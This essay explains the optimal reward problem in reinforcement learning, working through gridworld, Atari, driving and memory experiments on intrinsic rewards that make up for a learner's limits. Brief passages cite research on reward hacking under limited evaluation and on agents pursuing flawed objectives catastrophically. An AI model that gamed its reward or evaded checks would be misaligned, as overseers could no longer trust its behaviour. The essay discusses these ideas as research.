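# Why the best intrinsic reward depends on the learner's limits, and what happens when the learner outgrows it

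## The designer's reward, the learner's reward and what "more capable" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Designers usually reward the program for exactly what they care about, such as games won, parcels delivered or food found. Research since 2009 from the universities of Michigan and Massachusetts has shown that a learner that plans only a few moves ahead, or has too little time to learn, often achieves more of what the designer cares about when it is also rewarded for something else, such as novelty. The best extra reward depends on the learner's limits, so a reward that suits a weak learner may be a poor fit for a stronger one.

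Animals raise the same puzzle. Natural selection favours those that leave more offspring, yet animals work hard at things that don't directly affect how many offspring they have. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that spent hours solving mechanical puzzles for no outside reward, and later experimenters found that hungry rats would sometimes explore a new space before eating. According to one older theory, animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews the evidence against this theory. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such link, and the pleasure of exploring does not fade when food stops following it. Exploration therefore seems to be a drive, built into the animal's own reward.

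### How a reinforcement learner works

At each step the learner (called an agent in the literature) observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the learner receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards. Most learners discount that sum by multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 now.

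A value function gives the return that the learner can expect from each state onward. A corridor that leads to food may give no reward itself but still have a high value, because the learner tends to find food after entering it. The reward function stays fixed while the learner works out the values from experience. In a different maze, the values would be different even with the same reward function.

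Learners find good policies in two main ways. A model-free learner adjusts its estimates directly from what happens to it. The commonest method, Q-learning, keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* in every state *s*. After each step, which yields a reward *r* and a new state *s′*, the learner moves that number a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,]$$

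The learner usually takes the action with the highest number, but occasionally acts at random to keep discovering things.

A model-based learner builds a model of its world, for instance by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state. To plan, it then uses the model to predict the likely results of a sequence of actions and adds up the discounted rewards along the way. A planner of depth 5 stops after five actions, so a reward ten actions away doesn't affect its choice.

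Any real machine or animal produces its own reward signal, although textbook diagrams often show the reward coming from the outside world. A brain, for example, produces a reward signal when food arrives. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly shows the agent computing its own rewards. The reward is therefore a part that a designer builds and could have built differently.

### Two rewards instead of one

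A reward can score the learner's behaviour from the designer's point of view, and it can steer the learning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these uses evaluation and guidance, and observe that conventional practice uses one reward function for both. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the learner tries to maximise.

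*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) uses chess as a simple example. The designer wants the learner to win, so the objective reward comes only from winning. But that signal comes once a game, which makes it hard to learn from. The designer might add a reward for capturing the opponent's queen, even though the designer cares only about winning.

Once the two rewards can differ, choosing the internal one becomes an optimisation problem. In Sorg's notation, *M* is the environment, *G*(*R*) is the learner *G* running on internal reward *R*, and *h* is the history of everything that happens when that learner lives in that environment. *U*<sub>O</sub>(*h*) is the objective return, the total that the designer would award to such a history. The optimal reward problem is to find

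$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U_O(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,]$$

that is, to pick from a set of candidates the internal reward whose learner earns the highest expected objective return. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first posed the problem, with evolution in the designer's place and reproductive fitness as the objective. Their version averages over a whole family of environments, which comes to the same thing, since one can treat a family as a single environment that begins with a draw of lots.

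The formula includes the learner *G*, so a different learner can have a different best reward even when the environment and the objective stay the same. The later discussion of strong and weak learners depends on this. If the objective reward is among the candidates, the best reward cannot score below it, because the search could have picked the objective reward instead. The formula does not account for the computation the search requires.

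Most writers on AI safety worry about a different gap between two rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also gives the designer one reward function and the agent another, but there the agent's version is a flawed approximation, because nobody can write down human preferences exactly. In the optimal reward problem, the designer knows the objective exactly and deliberately gives the agent a different reward. But a departure chosen for one learner may act like a mistake in another.

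### A lifetime inside a search

Solving the problem takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a learner with a fixed internal reward learns for one lifetime in one environment. The outer loop, the reward search, runs many such lifetimes for each candidate reward, averages the objective score, and keeps the candidate with the highest average. The search captures what all the environments have in common, while the learner picks up the details specific to its own.

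The boxes experiment, which appears in both the 2009 and the 2010 paper, illustrates the loops. The world is a 6 × 6 grid, which barriers with gaps divide into four rooms. There are boxes in two of the four corners, which allows six possible layouts, and they stay in place throughout a life. The learner can move in four directions, open a box, or eat. A closed box holds food. When the learner opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the learner must eat during that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal leaves the learner satiated for one step and adds one point of fitness, and eating is the only way to gain fitness.

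The inner loop was ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0.99. For the outer loop, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 internal rewards. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box status, and did not depend on the learner's location. They scored each reward by average fitness over sampled environments (200 in the published curves). For each reward, they used the best of several settings for learning rate and random exploration, so that poor tuning would not lower its score.

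They ran one version in which boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps, and another in which life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. That half was a sort of childhood in which no behaviour could earn fitness. For comparison, they used the best reward that depended only on satiation, with one value for having just eaten and another for every other state. This is the objective reward with its two values freely tuned.

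| Learner's state | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: tuned objective reward | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: tuned objective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
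| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The rows for half-open boxes matter most. Opening a box has no fitness value of its own, and in the childhood version it has no value of any kind for 10,000 steps. Yet the winning rewards favour it. With food throughout, they give 0.1 or 0.2 for it. With food only in the second half, they give the hungry learner −0.01 for it, compared with −0.05 in every other hungry state. The small penalties for hunger also push the learner to try new actions. Its estimates start near zero, so any action that leaves it hungry soon looks worse than one it has not tried. A version of the objective reward without that penalty, which rewarded meals and gave zero otherwise, did far worse.

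Under the winning reward, the learner spent the period before food appeared running between the boxes and opening them. When food appeared at step 10,000, its fitness immediately began to rise at a nearly constant rate. With the tuned objective reward, the learner only then began to discover that boxes mattered. It also settled into a poorer habit of waiting by one box until the lid closed. Moving between the boxes earns more food because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter than that.

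The winning reward's form is more informative than its win, since it was the best of 54,000 rewards and was compared with a small subset of them. It is also informative that so narrow a range of rewards worked well. Some rewards led learners to keep both boxes open even more often than the winner did, but those learners neglected to eat. A companion experiment in the 2009 paper measured this sensitivity with a learner that could not eat while thirsty but gained no fitness from drinking. Of 3,240 rewards, every one that beat the tuned objective reward penalised thirst, and the best penalty was 0.04. Larger penalties made the same learner drink too much and eat too little, so a drive that helps at one strength can do harm at another.

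### Five ways to be more capable

"More capable" covers several different changes to a learner, and they need not come together.

- Planning depth: how many steps ahead the learner looks before it acts.
- Memory: how much of the past it can use. A forager that forgets which corners it has just emptied will search them again.
- Model accuracy: how well its predictions match what its actions really bring about.
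- Learning time: how much experience it gathers while its behaviour still counts.
- Range of actions: what it can do at all.

The first four correspond fairly closely to the limits that Sorg and colleagues call bounds. Their central claim is that a good internal reward makes up for part of the loss a bound causes. They add one more bound, which is how coarsely a learner groups similar states when it stores their values. The gains interact. For example, if the learner's model is false, planning deeper only produces a longer chain of false predictions.

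Giving a learner new actions differs from deepening its planning, which improves its choices among things it could already do. With new actions, it can bring about histories that never occurred during the reward search, so no candidate reward was scored on them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar formal argument about AI systems that use software tools. Under its assumptions, the number of aspects of behaviour that matter grows with the number of tool combinations, while checking effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the checked share shrinks towards zero. This is a theorem about a model, and how well it applies to real systems depends on how well they fit the assumptions.

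Theoretical work often treats several of these improvements as one. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, a very capable agent knows its environment and picks the best policy for its reward, which amounts to having perfect foresight, memory and model accuracy at once. This is convenient for proofs but hides which improvement changes the effect of a given drive.

### Two questions about an old drive

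Suppose a reward search has found a good internal reward for a weak learner, and that reward includes a drive, such as a liking for opening boxes. If the learner improves, we can run a new search for the stronger learner and check whether the re-optimised reward still includes the drive. We can also keep the old reward and check whether the stronger learner still behaves as the designer wants under this carried-over reward.

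In a clear example from Sorg, a learner in another 6 × 6 grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry an uneaten worm to a pond and eat a fish, worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg ran a separate reward search for each length of life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking, because a learner that took up fishing would have had too little time left to benefit from it. At 26,000 steps, the best internal reward became positive for fish and negative for worms.

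So if the designer searches again for the best reward for the longer-lived learner, the new reward no longer favors worms. The old reward would keep the learner eating worms and penalize it for eating the better food, however much time it now has. Strictly, a longer life is a change in the environment or in the designer's objective, as Sorg points out, and the learning algorithm stays the same. From the designer's side, though, the learner has still outgrown its reward.

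Knowing whether a new search would keep a drive is not enough to tell whether the old version is safe to leave in place. A bonus for trying unfamiliar actions may shrink to nothing as the learner runs out of unfamiliar actions. A new search might drop that bonus, but leaving it in would do little harm. Alternatively, a new search might keep a drive at a tenth of its old strength, in which case the drive is still useful but the carried-over version is too strong.

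The formula guarantees only that, in the same stronger learner and with the same candidates and environment, the re-optimised reward scores at least as well as the carried-over one. Whether the carried-over reward beats the plain objective reward there, or even whether the stronger learner does as well with the old reward as the weaker one did, has to be found out case by case. Researchers can rerun the search in a grid world, but they can't rerun human evolution for a cleverer human. Programmers who copied a human drive such as sympathy into a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by methods like the brain's, would be installing a carried-over reward.

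## Rewards that make up for short planning

Planning depth is the easiest limit on a learner to study because an experimenter can raise it one step at a time without changing anything else. Sorg and colleagues did this in 2010 with a simulated bird that hunts worms. Their paper also gives a general method for measuring how much of the performance lost to a limit can be recovered with a better reward.

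### Six agents

A designer chooses an agent's reward, which is either the objective reward or one found by search, and its other settings, such as planning depth and learning rate. Sorg and colleagues distinguish three cases for these other settings. The designer can keep some customary settings or find the best ones that the available computer can run. The third case is purely theoretical and has no limits, so the agent can follow any rule for turning past experience into actions. Combining the two reward choices with the three cases gives six agents.

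| Internal reward | Customary settings | Best settings within the limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective reward | A: conventional agent | B: best affordable conventional agent | C: unbounded agent with the objective reward |
| The best reward a search can find | D: conventional settings, better reward | E: best affordable agent of all | F: unbounded agent with a free choice of reward |

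Measured by the objective reward, their performance obeys

$$A \le B \le C \le F, \qquad A \le D \le E \le F, \qquad B \le E$$

Moving right or down in the table adds to the designer's options without removing any, so the best available agent cannot get worse. The ordering does not rank B against D, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to work on the settings or the reward.

The gap between B and C is the loss caused by the learner's limits. Sorg and colleagues claim that E is strictly better than B in many environments, meaning that a good internal reward closes part of that gap. The ordering guarantees only that E is no worse than B, so the claim needs experiments. Since finding the best settings is usually intractable, the experiments compare A with D. This comparison can overstate the benefit of the internal reward, because some of the improvement may only make up for poor settings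 in A.

The paper also conjectures that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate internal reward, so such rewards have less room to help as the designer's limits are lifted. The 2010 text applies the conjecture to agents E and F, but its reasoning, that unbounded agents can already maximise the objective reward, fits C and F. In his 2011 thesis, Sorg states the claim as fact for C and F.

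If C already behaves in the best possible way, no change of reward can improve its behavior. This doesn't imply that the benefit of changing the reward must shrink steadily as C approaches that point.

### A bird in three corridors

The bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid. Walls separate the rows except at the left edge, so each row is a dead-end corridor, and a worm lies at the right end of one of them. The bird can move in four directions or eat. Eating the worm leaves it satiated for one step, and a new worm immediately appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can always see its own location, its hunger and the worm. The objective reward is 1 per worm, and the designer cares only about the long-run average reward per step, so a slow start does not affect the score.

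The longest trip, from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one, takes six moves and a bite. The reward comes one step later, in the satiated state, so a planner needs a depth of 8 to find it from the start of the trip. A bird that always took the shortest path would eat about once every 6⅓ steps, or 0.158 worms per step.

The bird plans with a learned model. Its estimate *T̂*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the share of times that action *a* in state *s* has led to state *s′*, and it assumes that an action it has never tried in a state will change nothing. At depth *d* it computes

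$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\big], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

with γ = 0.99. It takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random. A bird with depth 0 gives every action a value of zero and so always acts at random.

Sorg and colleagues searched over internal rewards with two terms:

$$R_I(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

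The first term rewards the bird for eating, with φ<sub>E</sub> equal to 1 when the bird is satiated and 0 otherwise. The second is the recency bonus, in which *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. The bracket is 0 for an action taken one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten, and it stays below 1. The search sets only the two weights. With β<sub>E</sub> = 1 and β<sub>c</sub> = 0, the internal reward equals the objective reward.

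### One decision, worked by hand

In this example, the hungry bird is in the top-left cell, the worm is at the end of the bottom corridor, and the bird plans two steps ahead. It has already tried every action there and knows the results. To eat, it must go down twice, right twice and then bite, and the reward arrives on the sixth step.

Under the objective reward, the bird can't earn any reward within two steps, so all five actions have the value 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0 and it chooses at random. Moving up or left runs into the edge of the grid, eating does nothing, and moving right leads into an empty corridor. The chance that its next four choices are down, down, right and right is 1 in 625.

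Suppose the reward now includes the recency bonus, with illustrative weights of 1 for eating and 0.1 for recency. The bird went right two steps ago and has just come back, and it last went down ten steps ago. From the cell below, it could take an action it hasn't taken for 40 steps, and from the cell to the right, it could take one it hasn't taken for 20.

| Action | Steps since last taken | Bonus now | Best bonus on the next step | Value at depth 2 |
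|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 10 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.187 |
| Left (blocked) | 5 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.169 |
| Eat (no worm here) | 4 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.164 |
| Up (blocked) | 3 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.156 |
| Right | 2 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The bird breaks the tie by going down. The bonus for going down from that cell then drops to zero and builds up again while the bird does other things, so if the bird comes back soon, it will probably try something else.

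The bonus keeps the bird from repeating itself but contains no information about where the worm is. If the bird had gone down recently and right long ago, the same arithmetic would have sent it into the empty corridor. The bonus still helps, because the bird covers the grid faster than a random walk would and sooner reaches a cell from which its short planning is good enough. With a depth of 2, that is the worm's own cell, where eating is worth at least 0.99 and two steps of bonus add up to at most 0.199, so the bird eats. A much heavier bonus could outweigh the reward for eating, so the weights have to be searched for.

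As Sorg explains, the planner does not update the step counts while it looks ahead. A plan to bump into the same wall twice therefore counts the full bonus twice, although the second bump would earn nothing. The bonus is crude, but it suits a world where the food keeps moving. A bonus that faded with experience would leave the bird wandering at random again whenever a new worm appeared out of range.

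### The benefit at each depth

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched separately for the best reward, scoring each candidate over 10,000 steps. They then compared the winner with the objective reward over 200,000 steps, averaging the results of 200 trials.

The searched reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird doesn't use its reward at all, or at depths 8 and 9, where the objective reward already produced the best possible foraging. In between, the searched reward did much better, and its benefit rose and then fell as depth increased. At some depths, the bird with the searched reward ate at least as much as a bird with the objective reward that planned two steps deeper. With five actions to choose from, planning two more steps can mean examining 25 times as many sequences.

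The benefit first grows as the planner improves from nothing, because a planner has to be good enough to make use of a better reward. It then vanishes at the unbounded end, as the conjecture predicts, because the planner no longer needs one. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limit, though this experiment shows it only for planning depth in one very small world. "Unbounded" is also relative to that world, since a depth of 8 would be short in a larger grid.

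How the benefit varies with planning depth depends on which rewards the search can choose from. For any policy, Sorg constructs a reward that is 0 for the action the policy would choose and −1 for every other action. With this reward, even a planner of depth 1 follows the policy exactly. If the search had included such rewards, the bird could have foraged perfectly at depth 1, and the benefit would have been greatest there. But finding that reward requires solving the whole problem in advance, whereas the recency bonus helps without anyone knowing the solution.

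Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward at each planning depth and tested it at that same depth. They could easily have also given the reward tuned for, say, depth 3 to a planner of depth 8, but they didn't. Their results therefore don't directly show how well a reward works when it is carried over to a different depth. The lack of benefit at depth 8 also doesn't show that the best weight on the recency bonus there is zero. A small bonus might do as well as the objective reward alone, while a large one might send a competent bird on detours.

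### Larger planners

A designer with spare computing time could have the agent plan further ahead instead of changing its reward. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) compared these two options on 25 Atari video games. The planner was UCT, which simulates a limited number of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It simulated 100 futures of 100 frames each before choosing an action. The objective reward came from changes in the game score, and a neural network added a bonus for each action based on the last four screens. Training adjusted only this bonus, over at most 5,000 games.

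The bonus improved the planner's score significantly in 18 of the 25 games. In Q\*Bert, where a character hops around a pyramid and can fall off the edge, the average score rose from 2,706 to 47,599. The game takes many steps to register the lost life, but the learned bonus penalised the fatal hop immediately. Computing the bonus took extra time, so Guo and colleagues gave the planner without the bonus more time too, either to look twice as far ahead or to simulate twice as many futures. The planner with the bonus still beat the better of these two versions in 15 of the 18 games, but scored lower than the one that looked further ahead in Asterix, Robotank and Space Invaders.

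The comparison counts the time per decision but leaves out training. A network that assigns a separate bonus to each action on each screen can also come close to Sorg's construction, in which the reward specifies the policy. Much of the improvement may therefore come from knowledge of the game stored in the bonus during training, so these results are weaker evidence for simple, general drives such as a preference for actions not taken recently.

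Robotics offers a case with a much simpler reward. Roboticists usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. One common method, model predictive control, plans a few steps, carries out the first one and then plans again. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) simulated a car that planned 5 steps ahead in a 15-step task, with a slower car in front of it. Changing lanes adds cost immediately, because the car drives near the lane line, while the benefit of higher speed builds up later. With the true cost, the car braked and stayed in its lane, because most of the benefit came after the five steps it planned.

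Jain and colleagues then searched through 85 alternative cost functions and scored each by the true cost of the whole drive. The best one penalised the car for staying in the centre of its lane. Staying centred is normally desirable, but with this penalty the car changed lanes and the true cost fell by 86%. The cost function still worked when the cars started from different positions and speeds.

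Another of their scenarios shows that a reward can make up for the planner's weakness in a few situations but not in general. A human driver ahead is about to choose a lane, and the best plan is to wait and see which. The planner doesn't account for being able to replan later, so it slows down and commits too early. Planning with a cost function found by search cut the true cost by 49%. But when the search used fewer than five starting positions, the function it found often did worse from new positions than the true cost function did.

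Engineers still use the method. *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (2025) tunes the planner's cost function to compensate for a short horizon in simulated bodies. Like the Atari and driving experiments, it fits the cost to a given planner rather than testing what happens to an old cost when the planner's horizon grows.

A designer can also leave the rewards along the way unchanged and add an estimate of future reward at the point where planning stops. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) proved in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping, and that a perfect estimate fully corrects for short planning depth if that is the planner's only fault. The recency bonus therefore substitutes for an accurate estimate of future reward, which the bird lacks.

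*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), by the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh (not the Satinder Singh of the Michigan papers), shows how much that final estimate can matter. Singh studied a planner in a small world of two rooms joined by a door. The planner imagined 25 steps ahead and scored the last imagined state by its distance from the goal in the model's internal coding. At long range this score was almost useless, and beyond a certain distance it even improved as the planner moved away from the goal. The planner reached 13 of 50 goals that were 100 steps away. When Singh replaced the score with a learned estimate of how many steps remained, the planner reached 49 with the same model and the same 25-step horizon. This is one test environment, and the old score was itself faulty, so not all of the gain comes from compensating for short planning.

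### Paying for the search

The gains in the worm experiment don't account for the computation needed to find the reward. Bratman and colleagues addressed this problem in 2012 by distinguishing weak from strong mitigation. Weak mitigation occurs when some internal reward makes an agent do better than the objective reward would, however much computation it took to find. Strong mitigation, which is harder to achieve, occurs when a designer with a fixed computing budget does better by using part of it to search for a reward than by using all of it for planning.

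To test for strong mitigation, the researchers put the search for a reward inside the agent. A critic tries out internal rewards and evaluates them by the objective reward, and an actor plans with the critic's current reward. Both run during a single lifetime and share the same computing time. One version of the critic chose among 125 combinations of weights and used each for a while before evaluating it, while another adjusted the weights gradually.

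The first test used a 5 × 3 grid much like the bird's, with planners of depth 3 to 11. One valuable piece of food moved between the corridors, and each corridor also had an endless supply of food worth a hundredth as much. The candidate rewards combined the objective reward with a recency bonus, a bonus for rarely tried actions and a term for the distance to the valuable food. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallow planner with a reward search beat a deeper planner without one. With more time, the planner without a reward search won, and at depth 11 it behaved optimally.

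The crossover point varied with the task. In a larger grid with a UCT planner, it was about 8 milliseconds if the planner started with a correct model. If the planner had to learn its model, the reward search did better at every budget tested, partly because the bonuses also sped up model learning. In a simulated taxi task, the search helped below about 4 milliseconds, but only with a critic that could change the reward to suit the situation, in effect giving the taxi a series of subgoals. That critic did poorly when the taxi also had to learn its model.

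Bratman and colleagues also tested their agents on the board game Othello, against a fixed computer opponent. Searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per decision in some settings. But after learning over 30,000 games, the agents that searched for a reward scored better than those that only planned when both had the same time per decision.

The follow-up narrows the practical claim. In the 2010 experiment, any planner below depth 8 might benefit from a better internal reward. Once the computing time needed to find that reward is counted, a planner slightly short of the ideal depth may still benefit from one, but its designer would do better to spend the time on deeper planning. Searching for a reward is worthwhile mainly when computing time is scarce or when the reward also helps with another weakness, as it did with the learned models.

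Bratman and colleagues mention in a footnote that a computationally demanding search can still be worthwhile if the designer uses the resulting reward for long enough. Their own critic keeps revising the reward throughout the agent's life. A designer could instead search once and install the same fixed reward in many machines, so that one search serves them all. But the longer the designer reuses that reward, the more likely it is that a later machine will plan further ahead than the machine the reward was designed for.

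## Rewards that make up for missing memory and a wrong model of the world

A planner that can look any number of steps ahead can still fail if it forgets where it has already looked. Sorg and colleagues showed this with the same bird in the same three corridors. This time the bird has no limit on its planning depth, but it can see the worm only when standing on it. Otherwise the bird observes only its own location and whether it is hungry.

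### A bird that forgets where it has looked

The bird still learns its model by counting, and the model's predictions depend only on what the bird sees now. Suppose the bird has just eaten at the end of the top corridor. The next worm always appears in a different corridor, so the top one will stay empty until the bird eats somewhere else. The bird can't tell this from its current view. Its counts record only that stepping into the top end cell has sometimes revealed a worm, so the model gives another visit some chance of success. After one success and 99 failures, the estimate is still 1 in 100, although the true chance is zero.

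If the bird has never found a worm in the other corridors, its counts put the chance of finding one there at exactly zero. Under the objective reward, the top corridor therefore still looks best to the bird at any planning depth, however often it turns out to be empty. This inference from the counting rule fits Sorg's observation that the bird tends to get stuck exploring one location repeatedly. A bird that moves at random does better because it eventually wanders out of any corridor.

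| Bird | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Objective reward alone | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Full memory | – | – | 0.1153 | 9 |

Over 200 runs of 200,000 steps each, the bird with only the objective reward ate an average of fewer than two worms per run, while the random bird ate about 1,200.

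The recency bonus from the earlier experiment breaks the loop. Once the bird has stepped into the end cell and out again, the bonus for going back in is low, and the bonus for heading elsewhere keeps growing. As Sorg notes, the bird's history affects its reward but not its model or its plans. The reward's record of recent actions steers the bird roughly as a memory would, while the model keeps predicting worms in the wrong place. Recency gets nearly seven times the weight of eating because the bonus has to outweigh those false predictions as well as encourage exploration.

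The bird with the bonus eats about 65% as much as the bird with full memory, which remembers the corridor ends it has checked since its last meal.

A small theoretical example shows how badly a learner can do without memory, and how little memory it may need. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, describes two situations that look identical to the learner. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second situation, while action B gives −1 and changes nothing. In the second, B gives 1 and leads back to the first, while A gives −1 and changes nothing. A learner that always takes the same action gets 1 at most once and −1 on every other step, so its return is at best −98 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Choosing between the actions by coin toss raises the expected return to 0. Alternating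 between them, which requires remembering only the last action, gives at least 98, close to the 100 that a learner could get if it could tell the situations apart.

The learner has to remember only its last action to alternate. The recency bonus supplies that memory, because the action the learner didn't just take always has the higher bonus. A learner that followed only the bonus would alternate and earn at least 98.

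### When a bonus is no substitute for memory

Other tasks require the learner to remember far more. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested agents on a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent must remember which steps were safe. The researchers trained six neural networks, five with different kinds of memory and one with none, both with and without a bonus for novel observations.

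With one such bonus, E3B, the success rate of the network without memory fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. Among the networks with memory, RetNet's success rate rose from 16% to 56%, while that of the LSTM, an older design, rose only from 14% to 17%. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that exploration and memory are "complements, not substitutes".

This does not contradict the worm experiment, because the bird's task is easier. The bird recognises a worm on arrival, so it only needs to cover ground, whereas the agent on the hidden path has to reproduce a particular sequence of steps. The bonuses also work differently. The bird uses its record of recent actions, through the reward, each time it chooses a move. The hidden-path bonus changed the reward during training, but the network had no access to it when choosing an action, so without memory it couldn't tell whether it had already tried a cell in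 that episode. Malegaonkar and colleagues also used one bonus strength for every network, so they did not look for the best reward for the memoryless one.

A learner with enough memory may not need a bonus to explore. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to play a grid game repeatedly on the same layout. They rewarded it only for reaching the goal, and more for getting there faster. They varied how much of its past play the model could consult, measured in tokens, the small chunks into which such models divide their input. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the model scored 0.67 with 1,024 tokens of history, 0.12 with 256 and about 0 with 64. In the layout they mapped, the model with the long history tried a broad range of cells at first and later concentrated on routes to the goal.

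A new search for the best reward for such a learner might therefore give exploration little or no weight. But memory helped only when layouts repeated, and the training data came from random play, so the model did not have to find the goal by exploring on its own during training. Rentschler and Roberts also did not add a bonus to the model with the long memory, so we can't tell from their experiment whether an old exploration drive would hurt its performance.

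The hidden-path experiment suggests that it might. In one version, Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded every step forward along the path, so the networks could learn what to remember from the reward itself. Adding E3B then lowered RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61%, and it also hurt three of the other four networks with memory. A second bonus, which rewards only the first visit to a place in each episode, did much less harm. The bird's recency bonus builds up again after every visit, so it would still reward a bird with full memory for revisiting cells it knew to be empty.

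### A model that is wrong in one place

In the next experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird can always see the worm and can plan without limit, but its model is wrong about one part of the world. The worm alternates between the top-right and bottom-right corners. A dark room lies between them, made up of two cells that the bird's location sensor cannot distinguish. A longer route goes around the room. Each move has a 10% chance of sending the bird in a random direction.

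The bird's counts for the dark room combine moves from both cells, so its model predicts that a move may lead out on either side. The actual outcome depends on which cell the bird is in. With the objective reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step.

Sorg and colleagues then searched over rewards with three terms: one for eating, one for model error and one for novelty. The model makes three separate predictions, for the bird's location, the worm's location and the bird's hunger. After each move, the error δ for an outcome that happened is 1 minus its predicted probability, and for an outcome that didn't happen it is minus the predicted probability. The bird keeps a moving average μ of these errors for each combination of circumstances, action and outcome, starting from zero:

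$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + 0.1\,(\delta - \mu), \qquad \phi_\delta = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mu_i^2$$

The moving average of the error, μ, helps distinguish chance from a mistaken model. Suppose a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts this correctly. The error is +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 once, which averages zero. In the dark room, the model might give a 50% chance of coming out at the top, while the bird comes out there every time during a long run of attempts. The error is about +0.5 each time, and μ climbs towards 0.5. Over a whole life these errors could cancel, since the counts reflect moves from both cells, but μ moves away from zero during the run because it gives most weight to recent attempts.

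The novelty term is

$$\phi_n = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{n_i+1}$$

where *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the bird has taken this action in circumstances that the model treats as the same for prediction *i*. The term equals 1 for an untried action and 0.01 after 99 tries.

The search gave weights of 0.267 to eating, −0.963 to model error and 0.047 to novelty. The error weight is negative because the bird's plans are unreliable wherever its model is wrong, so it does better by avoiding those places. Sorg compares this motive to anxiety. But the model starts out wrong everywhere, and a bird that only avoided errors might never gather the experience to correct it. The positive novelty weight encourages the bird to try everything a few times. As the novelty reward fades, the bird returns to places it has learned to predict and avoids those where the errors persist.

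Some curiosity rewards reward model error instead of penalizing it, which would draw the bird into the dark room. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes the same problem in a visual attention system that spends most of its time watching static on a television. The paper discusses rewarding learning progress instead, or how much recent experience has improved the model. A bird with that reward would lose interest in the dark room once its model stopped improving. It might still walk in, though, because its model would still predict a way through.

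With the best internal reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0903 for the best possible behaviour that avoids the room.

### The same reward in a windy world

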